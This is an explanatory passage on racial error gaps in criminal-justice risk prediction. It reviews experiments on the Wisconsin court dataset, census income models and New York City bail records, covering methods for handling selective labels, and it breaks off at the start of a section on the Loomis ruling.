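Li, Goel and Ash (2022), three of the researchers who built the Wisconsin dataset, first used it to find out which features of training data change a model's error gaps. In *Data-Centric Factors in Algorithmic Fairness*, they kept the type of model fixed and varied the data, for example by training on fewer cases, on equal numbers of Black and white defendants, or on cases from different years. The amount of data made little difference to the gaps. The years the data came from and whether the model had information about race mattered more.

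Li and colleagues trained logistic regression models, which add up weighted inputs much like the points systems courts use, and XGBoost models, which combine many small decision trees and so can capture more complicated patterns. Both types used seven inputs: sex, type of offence, counts of earlier felonies, misdemeanours and criminal traffic offences, age at judgment, and age at first offence. Neither used race, except in experiments that tested its effect. Anyone with an estimated chance of reoffending above 50% counted as high risk.

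No court uses these models, so their error rates are not those of a working tool, but they are about as accurate as existing pretrial tools. The area under the curve was 0.70 for XGBoost and 0.68 for logistic regression, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for pretrial tools.

### Error rates for five racial groups

Li and colleagues trained the models on 70% of the data and tested them on the other 30%. The positive predictive values in the table follow from their error rates and each group's base rate. "Black" and "white" stand for the dataset's categories African American and Caucasian.

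| Group | XGBoost: false positive rate | XGBoost: false negative rate | XGBoost: positive predictive value | Logistic regression: false positive rate | Logistic regression: false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 24.5% | 47.9% | 65% | 16.7% | 62.4% |
| White | 21.6% | 51.1% | 60% | 14.8% | 63.3% |
| Hispanic | 20.2% | 56.7% | 58% | 12.9% | 69.0% |
| Native American | 32.7% | 40.3% | 70% | 24.0% | 51.9% |
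| Asian | 22.0% | 49.4% | 58% | 13.9% | 63.5% |

The gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants is about three percentage points with XGBoost and two with logistic regression. The gaps shrink slightly, to 2.6 and 1.4 points, with the dataset's alternative measure of reoffending, which allows for longer sentences. The widest gap is between Native American and Hispanic defendants, about 13 points for false positives and 16 for false negatives with XGBoost.

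Native American defendants have the highest recorded reoffending rate, at 56%, compared with 39% for Hispanic defendants. If both groups had XGBoost's overall positive predictive value and false negative rate, Chouldechova's identity would give a gap in false positive rates of about 20 percentage points. The actual gap is smaller because the high-risk label was more reliable for Native American defendants. It was correct for 70% of those who received it, compared with 58% of Hispanic defendants who did.

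Li and colleagues conclude that XGBoost is more unfair than logistic regression and not much more accurate. But XGBoost labelled 34% of cases high risk, compared with 25% for logistic regression, so it had more false positives in every group. The Black false positive rate is about 13% higher than the white rate in both models, so the relative gap hardly differs. A fairer comparison would have set the cutoffs so that each model labelled the same number of people high risk.

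These gaps are far smaller than the ones in Broward, and COMPAS itself is not the main reason. A logistic regression that Zafar, Valera and colleagues trained on the Broward file also had a wide gap, with false positive rates of 35% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants, as quoted by Ash and colleagues. Its accuracy was 67%, close to the 65% of the logistic regression in Wisconsin. The Broward gaps are larger partly because recorded reoffending rates differ by 12 points between Black and white defendants in the published Broward file and by only six in Wisconsin. Reoffending is also more common in the Broward file, so a 50% cutoff probably flags more people there.

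The Broward file could not have revealed a gap of two or three points between Black and white defendants, since its minimum detectable gap for those groups is 4.4 points. It also could not have revealed the 13-point gap between Native American and Hispanic defendants, because it includes only six Native American defendants who did not reoffend. The Wisconsin test set has about 7,800 Native American cases with no recorded new offence.

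### Training on more cases

Li and colleagues tested whether more data make a model fairer. They set aside 20% of the cases for testing and drew training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 cases from the rest. They repeated the draws to get 300 random samples.

For logistic regression, neither accuracy nor the gaps between Black and white defendants changed as the training set grew. With XGBoost, the smallest training set gave the largest false positive gap but the smallest false negative gap, and most differences were under one percentage point. A model trained on 500,000 cases was therefore no fairer overall than one trained on 1,000.

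Chen, Johansson and Sontag's work from 2018, which *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) summarises, helps to explain this. They approximate a group's error rate after training on n of its cases as:

Error rate = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term is the error from having too few cases, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. The second term, δ, is the error that remains no matter how many cases of the same kind researchers add. As the data grows, the error gap between two groups approaches the difference between their δ values.

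Suppose one group's error rate is 20% plus 1/√n and another's is 23% plus 2/√n, where n is the number of cases from each group. With 1,000 cases, the rates are about 23% and 29%, a gap of six points. The gap falls to four points with 10,000 cases and about three with 500,000, but more data can't reduce it below three. In Wisconsin, the logistic regression's gap seems to have been close to its minimum with only 1,000 cases, which is plausible for a model with seven inputs. A model with hundreds of inputs would probably need more data to get that close.

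Li and colleagues report the experiment's results only for the gap between Black and white defendants, the two largest groups. A random sample of 1,000 cases contains about 43 Native American and nine Asian defendants, so more data might well have changed the error rates for those groups.

The Broward file is too small for this experiment. Setting aside a test set would leave only about 4,000 people for training, and the test set would still be too small to detect changes of a point or less.

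Census data give a similar result. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built new datasets to replace Adult, the most popular benchmark in fairness research. They trained the same type of model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, first on data from 49,531 people surveyed in 1994 and then on data from about 1.6 million surveyed in 2018.

| Survey year | People | High earners correctly identified, white | High earners correctly identified, Black | Gap |
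|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 49,531 | 58.0% | 46.5% | 11.5 points |
| 2018 | 1.6 million | 66.5% | 51.7% | 14.8 points |

The gap grew even though the later dataset was 32 times as large. This comparison is weaker evidence than the Wisconsin experiment because the year changed along with the size. The prediction task changed too, since about a quarter of people earned more than $50,000 in 1994, compared with over a third in the 2018 dataset.

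Ding and colleagues also explain why people expect more data to help. After researchers found that commercial face recognition made many more mistakes on darker-skinned women, IBM trained its system on more varied photographs and reported a tenfold drop in errors for that group. A photograph usually contains enough information to identify a face, so with good enough data the error rate can approach zero for everyone. But a person's age and criminal record are not enough to determine whether that person will reoffend, so some errors are unavoidable, and more data cannot stop them from falling unequally across groups.

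### Balancing the groups

Another common proposal is to balance the training data so that a model does not learn mainly from the largest group. Li and colleagues tried five versions of this, all made by randomly removing cases, and repeated each one 30 times. The last column of the table gives the approximate reoffending rate in each training set, calculated from the dataset's totals assuming the other three groups stay unchanged. The rate in the full dataset is 42%.

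| Training set | Cases removed | Reoffending rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer white defendants | White cases, until there are 32 for every 100 Black cases | 45% |
| Equal numbers | White cases, until the groups are the same size | 44% |
| Equal base rates | Black defendants who reoffended | 41% |
| Wider base rate difference | White defendants who reoffended, until the difference doubles to 12 points | 39% |
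| Balanced outcomes | White cases, until the groups have equal numbers of reoffenders and of non-reoffenders | 46% |

None of these changes removed the gaps. The balanced outcomes version, which equalises both group sizes and base rates, produced the largest gaps. Li and colleagues found this surprising and left the explanation to future work.

The fixed 50% cutoff probably contributed to the wider gap. Balancing outcomes makes reoffending more common in the training data than in any other version. A model trained on these data will tend to estimate a higher risk for everyone, so more people cross the cutoff and false positives rise in both groups. If they rise by the same proportion in each group, the gap also widens. Li and colleagues could have checked this by adjusting the cutoff for each model so that it labelled the same number of people high risk.

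Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) found a similar problem in hospital data. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, they trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, the extra patients improved accuracy for white and Black patients but almost always reduced it for patients in the category "Other". Raising a group's share of the training data did not reliably help that group. Accuracy was lower where the model's predicted rate of the outcome for a group was further from the true rate. Removing cases can create this kind of mismatch. Combining extra data with a correction to the model's estimates after training gave the best results.

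Some of the variation between the hospitals is probably due to chance. Each test used 400 patients, so a group that makes up a tenth of them has only 40. The standard error of that group's measured accuracy could be about six percentage points.

This experiment would fail in Broward for the same reason. The gaps Li and colleagues compared were all only a few points wide, and removing people to balance the groups would leave even fewer for training.

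### Changes between 2000 and 2018

Courts use risk assessment tools on people whose cases come after the training data ends. To imitate this, Li and colleagues trained models on two consecutive years of cases and tested them on later cases. The first model was trained on cases from 2000 and 2001 and tested on cases from 2003 and 2004. They then moved the window forward a year at a time, giving 14 models of each type.

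The false positive gap between Black and white defendants fell from about eight points in the earliest window to under two in the latest, while the area under the curve stayed fairly stable. A researcher who checked only overall accuracy would have missed almost all of this change. The three-point gap for the full dataset is therefore an average of years with very different gaps.

The test cases also changed from one window to the next, so Li and colleagues ran a second version that tested every model on the same cases, drawn from all years. Models trained on older data again had much larger gaps. In the later windows, the logistic regression's false negative gap changed direction, so it missed Black reoffenders slightly more often than white ones.

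One explanation is that the groups really became more alike. Li and colleagues found that recorded reoffending fell over the period and that the racial difference in it narrowed. A smaller difference in reoffending tends to narrow the false positive gap. This could explain much of the first result, but it is a less convincing explanation for the second, because every model was tested on the same cases.

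Incomplete early records could explain part of both. The average number of recorded prior offences was about four times as high in 2018 as in 2000, and Li and colleagues suspect that this mostly reflects missing records rather than a change in offending. A model trained on the 2000 data could learn to treat a defendant with three recorded priors as very high risk, because that number would be unusual. By 2015, with more complete records, three priors would be ordinary, but the old model would still give the defendant a high score. If Black defendants have more recorded priors on average, they would receive these inflated scores more often.

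The size of the distortion could also differ by race if the counties that left out older cases have unusually many or few Black defendants.

Researchers could test this explanation with the public dataset by leaving out cases from before 2005, counting only the convictions from the five years before each remaining case, and repeating the experiment. Everyone's history would then cover the same length of time. If the gap still fell, missing records would be a much less likely explanation.

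Ding and colleagues found the opposite pattern in census data. When they tested models trained on 2014 data on each year through 2018, accuracy fell slightly, while the gaps between groups stayed almost constant. The period was much shorter than Wisconsin's, but the census survey also asks similar questions every year, and people are legally required to answer. The contrast suggests, but does not prove, that changes in record-keeping caused some of Wisconsin's trend.

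The Broward file covers assessments from only two years, so it could not have shown a trend of any size.

### Neighbourhood data

The gaps between Black and white defendants narrowed on every measure, with both types of model, when Li and colleagues added nine facts about each defendant's zip code. These included median income, population density, the share of residents eligible for food stamps and the shares who are Black and Hispanic. XGBoost also became slightly more accurate. The researchers were testing a concern that critics often raise about using a defendant's address in a risk score, which is that US neighbourhoods are segregated, so an address can stand in for race.

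This contradicts an earlier result from Broward. In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, Jabri (2019) combined ProPublica's data with defendants' addresses from the county clerk for a sample of 4,775 men. Jabri used half of them to estimate how strongly COMPAS scores depended on facts about a defendant's neighbourhood, such as its poverty rate, after accounting for age, charge and criminal history. Jabri then subtracted the estimated neighbourhood effect from each score in the other half and labelled the same number of men high risk.

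| | False positive rate, Black men | False positive rate, white men | Gap | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original COMPAS scores | 50.7% | 21.9% | 28.8 points | 62.8% |
| Neighbourhood part removed | 47.5% | 27.1% | 20.4 points | 62.5% |

Neighbourhood facts accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores that Jabri could explain, but 21% of the average difference between Black and white men's scores. On these figures, using neighbourhood facts widens the false positive gap by about eight points and adds almost nothing to accuracy.

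The two studies asked different questions, so both results could be right. Li and colleagues trained new models with and without neighbourhood data, weighting those data however best predicted a new offence. Jabri started from the scores of an existing tool, COMPAS, and did not have most of its inputs. People in poorer areas may also be more likely to be out of work or to have friends with criminal records, and COMPAS includes questions about both. Subtracting the part of the score linked to neighbourhood could therefore also remove some of the effect of those answers. Jabri assumed that the missing inputs were unrelated to neighbourhood, and acknowledged that the results would mean something different if they were related.

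It is still unclear why neighbourhood data narrowed the gap in Wisconsin. Li and colleagues suggest that the data may have removed the influence of a confounding factor. For example, if city courts convict people of fewer minor repeat offences than rural courts, a model that can distinguish city from rural cases would lower its estimates for city defendants, who may be disproportionately Black. Those lower estimates would reflect how the courts operate as well as how defendants behave.

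ProPublica's published file has no neighbourhood data, but Jabri added it, and the resulting sample was probably large enough to detect a change of eight points. A sample that size could not have detected the change in Wisconsin, where the gap was only two or three points to begin with.

### Race as an input and separate models

When Li and colleagues gave the models each defendant's race, the gaps widened significantly and accuracy barely improved. Black defendants have a higher recorded reoffending rate, so a model that uses race can give a Black defendant a higher risk estimate than a white defendant whose record is otherwise the same. Li and colleagues warn that race might not have this effect in other data.

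The researchers then trained separate models for Black and white defendants. In theory, this could help a smaller group, because a shared model may fit the majority's patterns better than the smaller group's. The table compares the results, with gaps calculated from unrounded rates.

| Model | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, one model trained on all groups | 24.5% | 21.6% | 3.0 points |
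| XGBoost, a separate model for each group | 29.5% | 19.8% | 9.7 points |
| XGBoost, Black defendants' model used for both | 29.5% | 28.2% | 1.3 points |
| Logistic regression, one model trained on all groups | 16.7% | 14.8% | 1.9 points |
| Logistic regression, a separate model for each group | 25.3% | 12.8% | 12.5 points |
| Logistic regression, Black defendants' model used for both | 25.3% | 24.7% | 0.6 points |

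Separate models more than tripled the false positive gap with XGBoost and made it more than six times as wide with logistic regression. They also raised accuracy for Black defendants by 0.6 points with XGBoost and 1.6 points with logistic regression. Accuracy for white defendants stayed the same or fell slightly.

The wider gap comes from using different models for the two groups, not from anything peculiar to the Black defendants' data. When Li and colleagues scored everyone with the model trained only on Black defendants, the gap was smaller than with the shared model, although many more people in both groups were wrongly labelled high risk. This also weakens the cutoff explanation for the balancing experiment, because labelling more people high risk did not widen the gap here.

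The separate logistic regressions show the conflict between ProPublica and Northpointe unusually clearly. With the shared model, 66% of high-risk labels were correct for Black defendants and 63% for white defendants. With separate models, about 63.5% were correct for both groups. The separate models are almost perfectly fair by Northpointe's standard, yet the two groups' false positive rates differ by 12.5 points.

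A designer who wants smaller error gaps may still have reason to use race. One way to equalise error rates is to set a separate cutoff for each group, which requires knowing who belongs to which. Li and colleagues tested whether race could improve predictions, but not whether it could be used to correct them.

This is the only experiment whose result might have been detectable in a Broward-sized sample. A 30% test set is large enough to detect a change of about six points when two models mostly agree, and the change in the logistic regression was nearly 11 points. But the separate models would have been trained on only about 2,200 Black and 1,500 white defendants, so their results would have varied more from one split to the next.

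### Driving offences

The gap also varies widely by type of offence. Li and colleagues found that most of the overall gap came from criminal traffic cases, which make up a quarter of the dataset. For felonies and misdemeanours, the gap between Black and white defendants was relatively small and often in the opposite direction.

Training a separate model on traffic cases narrowed the error gap for those cases, with little change in accuracy. But when Li and colleagues applied the traffic model to every type of offence, its gaps were wider than the shared model's. A court that used one tool for every offence would have to choose the tool's training cases carefully.

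About 43% of the criminal traffic cases involve driving with a suspended or revoked licence. More than 55% of suspensions in Wisconsin are solely for failing to pay a ticket, according to the ACLU of Wisconsin's *AB 421/SB 404* (2023), a briefing against a bill to raise the penalties for such driving. A person who cannot afford the ticket but has to drive to work can easily accumulate cases. Police also have to stop a driver to discover the offence, and the Milwaukee television station TMJ4 reported an estimate that Black drivers in the city were 9.5 times as likely as white drivers to be stopped in 2020. This makes it hard to know how much of the gap in traffic cases reflects driving rather than money and policing.

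A change in the law may also explain part of the downward trend. By 2023, driving with a suspended or revoked licence generally carried a civil forfeiture, and the Wisconsin dataset leaves out cases with only forfeiture charges. If the state reduced the penalty between 2000 and 2018, some of the cases with the widest gaps would be missing from the later years. But Li and colleagues found only slight changes in the mix of felonies, misdemeanours and traffic offences, so this is unlikely to be the main cause.

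The Broward file would have been poorly suited to studying this pattern. If a quarter of its defendants faced traffic charges, the smallest detectable gap among them would be about nine points in the whole file and 16 in a 30% test set. ProPublica also excluded traffic tickets from its measure of reoffending, so the outcome measure differed too.

### Whether the results hold elsewhere

The Wisconsin results come from one state and may not hold in others. Ding and colleagues trained an income model on each state's census data and tested it on the other 49. Accuracy and the racial gap in predictions could each rise or fall in the new state. A model adjusted to give Black and white people equal rates of favourable predictions in one state often failed to do so in another.

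The effects of fairness methods varied just as much. One method, which rewrites the data before training to hide group membership, reduced the racial gap in predictions by about ten points in some states and hardly at all in others. Another, which sets a different cutoff for each group, lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others. A researcher who tested either method in only one state could have reached very different conclusions about how well it works, depending on the state.

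Courts may differ at least as much as states do in a census survey, because police, prosecutors and judges all influence what enters the record. Li and colleagues left differences between counties to future work, but researchers could use the dataset's county codes to train a model in one county and test it in another. The average county has about 20,000 cases, though, and many rural counties probably have too few Black defendants for researchers to detect a gap of two or three points.

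## New York City bail records and the outcomes nobody observes

Researchers can calculate a risk tool's error rates only for people who had a chance to reoffend. A defendant jailed until trial cannot miss a court date or commit a new offence outside jail, so researchers cannot observe what that person would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper, named this problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes, or "labels", enter the data. The Wisconsin dataset has a version of it because outcomes are missing for most people with long sentences. New York City's bail records offer a partial solution because they identify the judge in each case, and some judges release far more people than others.

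### How detention can hide an error gap

Suppose a tool scores two groups, each with 600 people who would stay out of trouble if released. Judges release 90% of those labelled low risk in both groups, but only 40% of those labelled high risk in group A, compared with 80% in group B.

| People who would stay out of trouble | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 240 | 150 |
| Labelled low risk | 360 | 450 |
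| True false positive rate | 40% | 25% |
| Labelled high risk and released | 96 | 120 |
| Labelled low risk and released | 324 | 405 |
| False positive rate among released people | 23% | 23% |

A researcher who sees only the released people finds 96 false positives among 420 people in group A and 120 among 525 in group B. Both rates are 23%, so the data hide a true gap of 15 percentage points. If judges released only 30% of group A's high-risk people, the measured rate for group A would fall to 18%, and the tool would seem to wrongly flag people in group B more often. By detaining so many of group A's high-risk people, judges remove many of the tool's mistakes from the data. With six million people in each group instead of 600, the estimates would be just as wrong, but their narrow confidence intervals would make them look more trustworthy.

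Detention does not always distort the gap this much. If judges had released 80% of high-risk people in both groups, the measured gap would have been about 14 points.

### Testing an algorithm against judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) tested whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than New York City's judges. The data covered 758,027 cases, from arrests between November 2008 and November 2013, in which a judge decided whether to release the defendant. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so the researchers trained the algorithm to predict missed court dates. It used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

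Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those they released missed court. The judges may have underestimated the risk, or they may have understood it and been reluctant to jail people. To separate these explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, where chance largely determined who heard which case. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83% of defendants and the strictest fifth about 61%.

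If stricter judges differed only in their tolerance for risk, the extra people they detained would be the riskiest of those lenient judges released. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have drawn all their extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group, so the judges seem to have ranked defendants' risk badly.

The records include outcomes only for defendants whom judges released, so the next test could not evaluate releasing people the judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues instead started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and let the algorithm detain more of them, riskiest first, until it matched the stricter judges' detention rates. On average, the stricter judges detained 13 percentage points more defendants than the lenient ones, which reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. The algorithm would have reduced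 them by 32.9% with the same number of detentions. It could also have matched the judges' 18.7% reduction by detaining only 6.3 percentage points more defendants than the lenient judges.

An algorithm that made every decision would also release some people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by about 25% without detaining more people, or detain 42% fewer people without more missed court dates. Rearrests for violent crimes would fall by 15% in the first case. In a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants, the corresponding gains were about 19% and 25%.

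The assumption may be wrong because judges see things that the records omit, such as how a defendant behaves in court. So Kleinberg and colleagues also tried the worst case, in which everyone detained by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The gains in New York fell to about 14% and 18.5%, which are still substantial. But the simulations also assume that judges always follow the algorithm, and judges in the PSA trial did not always do so.

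The algorithm's effect on the racial make-up of the jail population depends on how a court uses it. At the judges' current release rate, 90.1% of the people it detained would belong to racial or ethnic minorities, compared with 88.9% under the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues report that a suitably designed version could reduce both missed court dates and the Black and Hispanic shares of the jail population. But a jail's racial make-up is weak evidence of error rates, because two systems could detain the same number of Black defendants while one of them detained many more who would have returned to court.

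### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimated those error rates from records covering the same five years. Their sample has 595,186 cases with Black or white defendants, heard by 268 judges who each had at least 100 cases. They count a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends as pretrial misconduct. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. They wanted to know how much of this difference remained between white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released.

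To find out, they needed the share of each group that would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. Based on the records alone, that share could be anywhere from 20% to 44% for white defendants and from 23% to 54% for Black defendants. The low end of each range assumes that none of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, and the high end assumes that all of them would have.

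A judge who released everyone would reveal the answer, provided that the court assigned her cases at random. No such judge exists, so Arnold and colleagues estimated what her records would look like:

1. For each judge, they calculated the release rate and the misconduct rate among released defendants, separately by race. They adjusted both for the courtroom, shift and date.
2. They plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and fitted a curve for each race.
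3. They extended each curve to a release rate of 100%.
4. They used the two resulting misconduct rates to calculate how often judges released people who would, and would not, have committed misconduct.

In an invented example of the third step, misconduct is 28% among people released by judges who free 70% of defendants, 31% for judges who free 80%, and 34% for judges who free 90%. Misconduct rises with leniency because more lenient judges release riskier people. A straight line through these points reaches 37% at a release rate of 100%. In New York, the researchers' preferred curves gave misconduct rates of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

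The fourth step is simple arithmetic. If μ is a group's misconduct rate when everyone is released, then:

Release rate for people who would not commit misconduct = share of group released without misconduct / (1 − μ)

Release rate for people who would commit misconduct = share of group released with misconduct / μ

The citywide averages show how this works.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 56.3% | 46.4% |
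| Released, misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Detained | 23.3% | 30.5% |
| Estimated misconduct if everyone were released (μ) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Release rate for people who would not commit misconduct | 86% | 82% |
| Release rate for people who would | 59% | 53% |

Judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants in both categories, by about four and six percentage points. Weighting these differences by each category's estimated share of all defendants gives about 4.7 points. Arnold and colleagues calculated the difference judge by judge, adjusting for court and time, and got 4.2 points, or 62% of the 6.8-point adjusted difference in release rates. The rest reflects the higher estimated misconduct rate among Black defendants.

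They call the 4.2 points disparate impact, a legal term for a practice that harms a protected group without adequate justification, whatever its intention. They estimate that 87% of the judges treated Black defendants less favourably by this measure, and that the gap was wider among stricter judges. Closing the gap would have meant releasing roughly 2,600 more Black defendants a year.

Many studies of discrimination adjust for charges and criminal record before comparing racial groups. That adjustment would have reduced the estimate here to 3.5 points. Arnold and colleagues argue against it because a longer record can result from harsher policing, and a judge who relies on the record passes that disadvantage on. They instead compare people by what they would do after release. Their method still depends on new arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime, but they found a similar gap when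 they counted only missed court dates.

### Error gaps in algorithms

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) applied the method to an algorithm of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues had used. They trained it on released defendants, without race or sex as inputs, and had it recommend release for 73% of defendants, the share the judges released. This required one more extrapolation for each race, to estimate the share of all defendants of that race whom the algorithm would recommend for release and who would then commit misconduct. The estimates were 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. Dividing each estimate by the misconduct rate for that race gives the algorithm's false negative rate.

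In the table, detention or a recommendation for it counts as a high-risk label. The rates are approximate and calculated from the two papers' published figures.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Judges: false positive rate | 14% | 18% |
| Judges: false negative rate | 59% | 53% |
| Algorithm: false positive rate | 15% | 17% |
| Algorithm: false negative rate | 65% | 49% |

The algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, averaged over those who would and would not have committed it. The gap was 6.7 points for a simpler formula modelled on a common pretrial tool. Most of the algorithm's gap came from defendants who would have committed misconduct, and the difference in false positive rates was not statistically significant.

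By this measure, the algorithm treated the groups less equally than the judges, whose gap was 4.2 points. This does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that an algorithm can rank defendants more accurately than judges do, because an algorithm can be more accurate overall and still have a wider gap between groups. The two algorithms also predicted different outcomes, since Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm predicted only missed court dates.

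Arnold and colleagues also calculated the gap from released defendants alone, as a researcher without judge identifiers would have to. The result was only 1.2 points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Selective labels biased the estimate much less in New York than in the invented example because the judges released most defendants of both races, so fewer mistakes were hidden. The bias could be larger in a court that detains more people or treats the groups more differently.

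### Building an algorithm without the gap

In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) went on to change the algorithm itself. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version of the paper in June 2025. They studied linear models, which add up weighted inputs, as most pretrial tools do. A conventional linear model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher on average than it gave white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

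In a linear model, the gap is the sum of each input's contribution:

Gap in scores = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γₖβₖ

Here β is the weight on an input, and Γ is the racial difference in that input among people with the same potential for misconduct. Suppose that, among such people, a prior felony conviction is ten percentage points more common for Black defendants, and that the model adds eight points of risk for having one. That input then contributes 0.8 points to the gap. In the real data, nearly all the inputs raised Black defendants' scores.

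The correction subtracts each input's Γ from every Black defendant's value for that input and then refits the model. This makes every Γ zero, so the gap disappears whatever weights the model uses. Estimating Γ requires the outcomes of detained people, which are not observed, so Arnold and colleagues again extrapolated across judges to estimate the missing averages.

The corrected model's mean squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's, which the paper calls a rare "free lunch" because the method improves both fairness and accuracy. Correcting for selective labels alone reduced the error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial gap. Removing the racial differences in the inputs then eliminated the gap and slightly reduced accuracy. A version that removed those differences using only data on released defendants also left no statistically significant gap, which suggests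 that courts without suitable data on judges could still use part of the method.

Adjusting a model's inputs by race may be illegal because it could count as disparate treatment, which means deliberately treating people differently because of race. But a conventional model could violate the law on disparate impact, and Arnold and colleagues describe the legal position as unclear. They also acknowledge that a model that is fair by their definition will generally fail at least one other definition of fairness.

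### Why judge identifiers and large samples matter

These methods require data on which judge heard each case. Without it, a researcher cannot tell a lenient judge's cases from a strict one's, and has no curve to extend. The Broward file has no judge identifiers, so researchers cannot use these methods on it.

The COMPAS dataset would be too small for this analysis. Each point on Arnold and colleagues' plot is one judge's misconduct rate for defendants of one race. A New York judge with the minimum of 100 cases would have released about 36 Black defendants, and the standard error of their misconduct rate would be about eight percentage points. For the average judge, who had about 2,200 cases, the standard error would be less than two points. Extending the curve beyond most judges' release rates then magnifies the remaining error.

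With 595,186 cases, the standard errors of the two estimated misconduct rates were 1.4 and 1.6 points. The 6,172-person version of the Broward file is 96 times smaller, so the same method would probably have standard errors around ten times as large. At 14 to 16 points, they would be larger than the nine-point difference between the groups' misconduct rates in New York.

The Wisconsin dataset does have judge codes and enough cases to attempt a similar correction for its missing outcomes. Researchers would first have to show that the courts assign cases to judges at random.

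### Objections to the judge comparisons

If some judges get riskier defendants than others, differences in their defendants' misconduct do not reflect leniency alone. New York rotates judges through shifts and brings most defendants to court soon after arrest, so lawyers and police have little chance to choose a judge. Arnold and colleagues also tested whether defendants' recorded characteristics predicted how lenient their judge was, and found no significant relationship for either race, although the result for Black defendants was close to the conventional threshold (p = 0.101). Judges' defendants could still differ in ways the records omit.

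Judges might also influence misconduct in ways other than releasing people, such as through the amount of bail they set. Arnold and colleagues concede that they cannot fully test this, but think it unlikely to matter much because bail judges handle only one decision in a case.

Extrapolation is the weaker step because no judge releases everyone, and the curve could bend where there are no data. Arnold and colleagues tried three kinds of curve, which gave gaps between 4.2 and 5.4 points. They also tested the method on *predicted* misconduct, which they could calculate even for detained people. The extended curves came close to the true averages, though the confidence interval for white defendants narrowly missed the true average.

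They also calculated a range for the gap without extrapolating, by assuming nothing about the people whom lenient judges detained. The gap is between two and nine points based on judges who released 80% of defendants, and between four and seven based on those who released 90%. It would be zero only if the misconduct rate were 17 points higher among Black defendants than among white defendants, nearly twice the estimated difference. This is strong evidence that a gap exists, but its size is less certain. When the researchers allowed each judge's behaviour to change over time, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out zero.

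Another objection is that judges are inconsistent. Many studies of this type assume that a strict judge detains everyone a lenient judge would detain, plus some others. Real judges disagree about who is risky, and some assess risk better than others. Arnold and colleagues' method avoids the assumption about strict and lenient judges and requires only that average misconduct follows the fitted curve as release rates rise. Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison does require that lenient judges have no special skill at spotting risks the records omit. To check this, they trained a model on people whom lenient judges had released and used it to predict the behaviour of people whom stricter judges had released. The predictions were about right, whereas they would have been too low if the lenient judges had been unusually skilled.

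*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that methods that compare decision-makers learn from the cases on which they disagree. New York judges almost always deny bail for murder, kidnapping and arson, so comparing judges reveals almost nothing about how those defendants would behave if released. These cases, together with high-level drug offences, make up only about 0.8% of Arnold and colleagues' sample, but the share could be much larger in a dataset of serious felonies.

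### Comparing algorithms without random assignment

Many courts do not assign judges at random, so researchers have recently looked for conclusions that do not depend on random assignment. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers repeated decisions such as lending, where a bank can learn whether someone will repay only by lending to them. The paper shows that simple fixes do not guarantee fairness, and proposes an algorithm that accounts for errors in its estimates of the missing outcomes. In partly simulated tests, the algorithm performed about as well as one given every true outcome.

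In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask whether a court could replace its current algorithm with one that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. They make no assumption about how judges choose whom to release. For some algorithms, they can construct a replacement that is better regardless of what the detained people would have done if released. This could matter in US discrimination cases, which sometimes depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

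The result applies to the difference between the shares of each group that an algorithm recommends for release, a measure of fairness that does not depend on outcomes. For measures that do, such as gaps in error rates, Liu and colleagues assume that released and detained people with the same recorded characteristics are equally risky, and that everyone has some chance of release. The first assumption can fail when judges act on something unrecorded that they see in court, and the second when all judges refuse bail for the same charge. The October 2026 draft contains no applications to real data, but Liu and colleagues are preparing some.

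## Large-sample audits of risk tools in use

In July 2016, two months after ProPublica published its article on COMPAS, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* that judges could consult the tool at sentencing, although the state had not tested how well it predicted reoffending there. Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales, and the trial judge mentioned this when denying him probation. Loomis argued that he could not challenge his score because the company behind COMPAS kept the formula secret.

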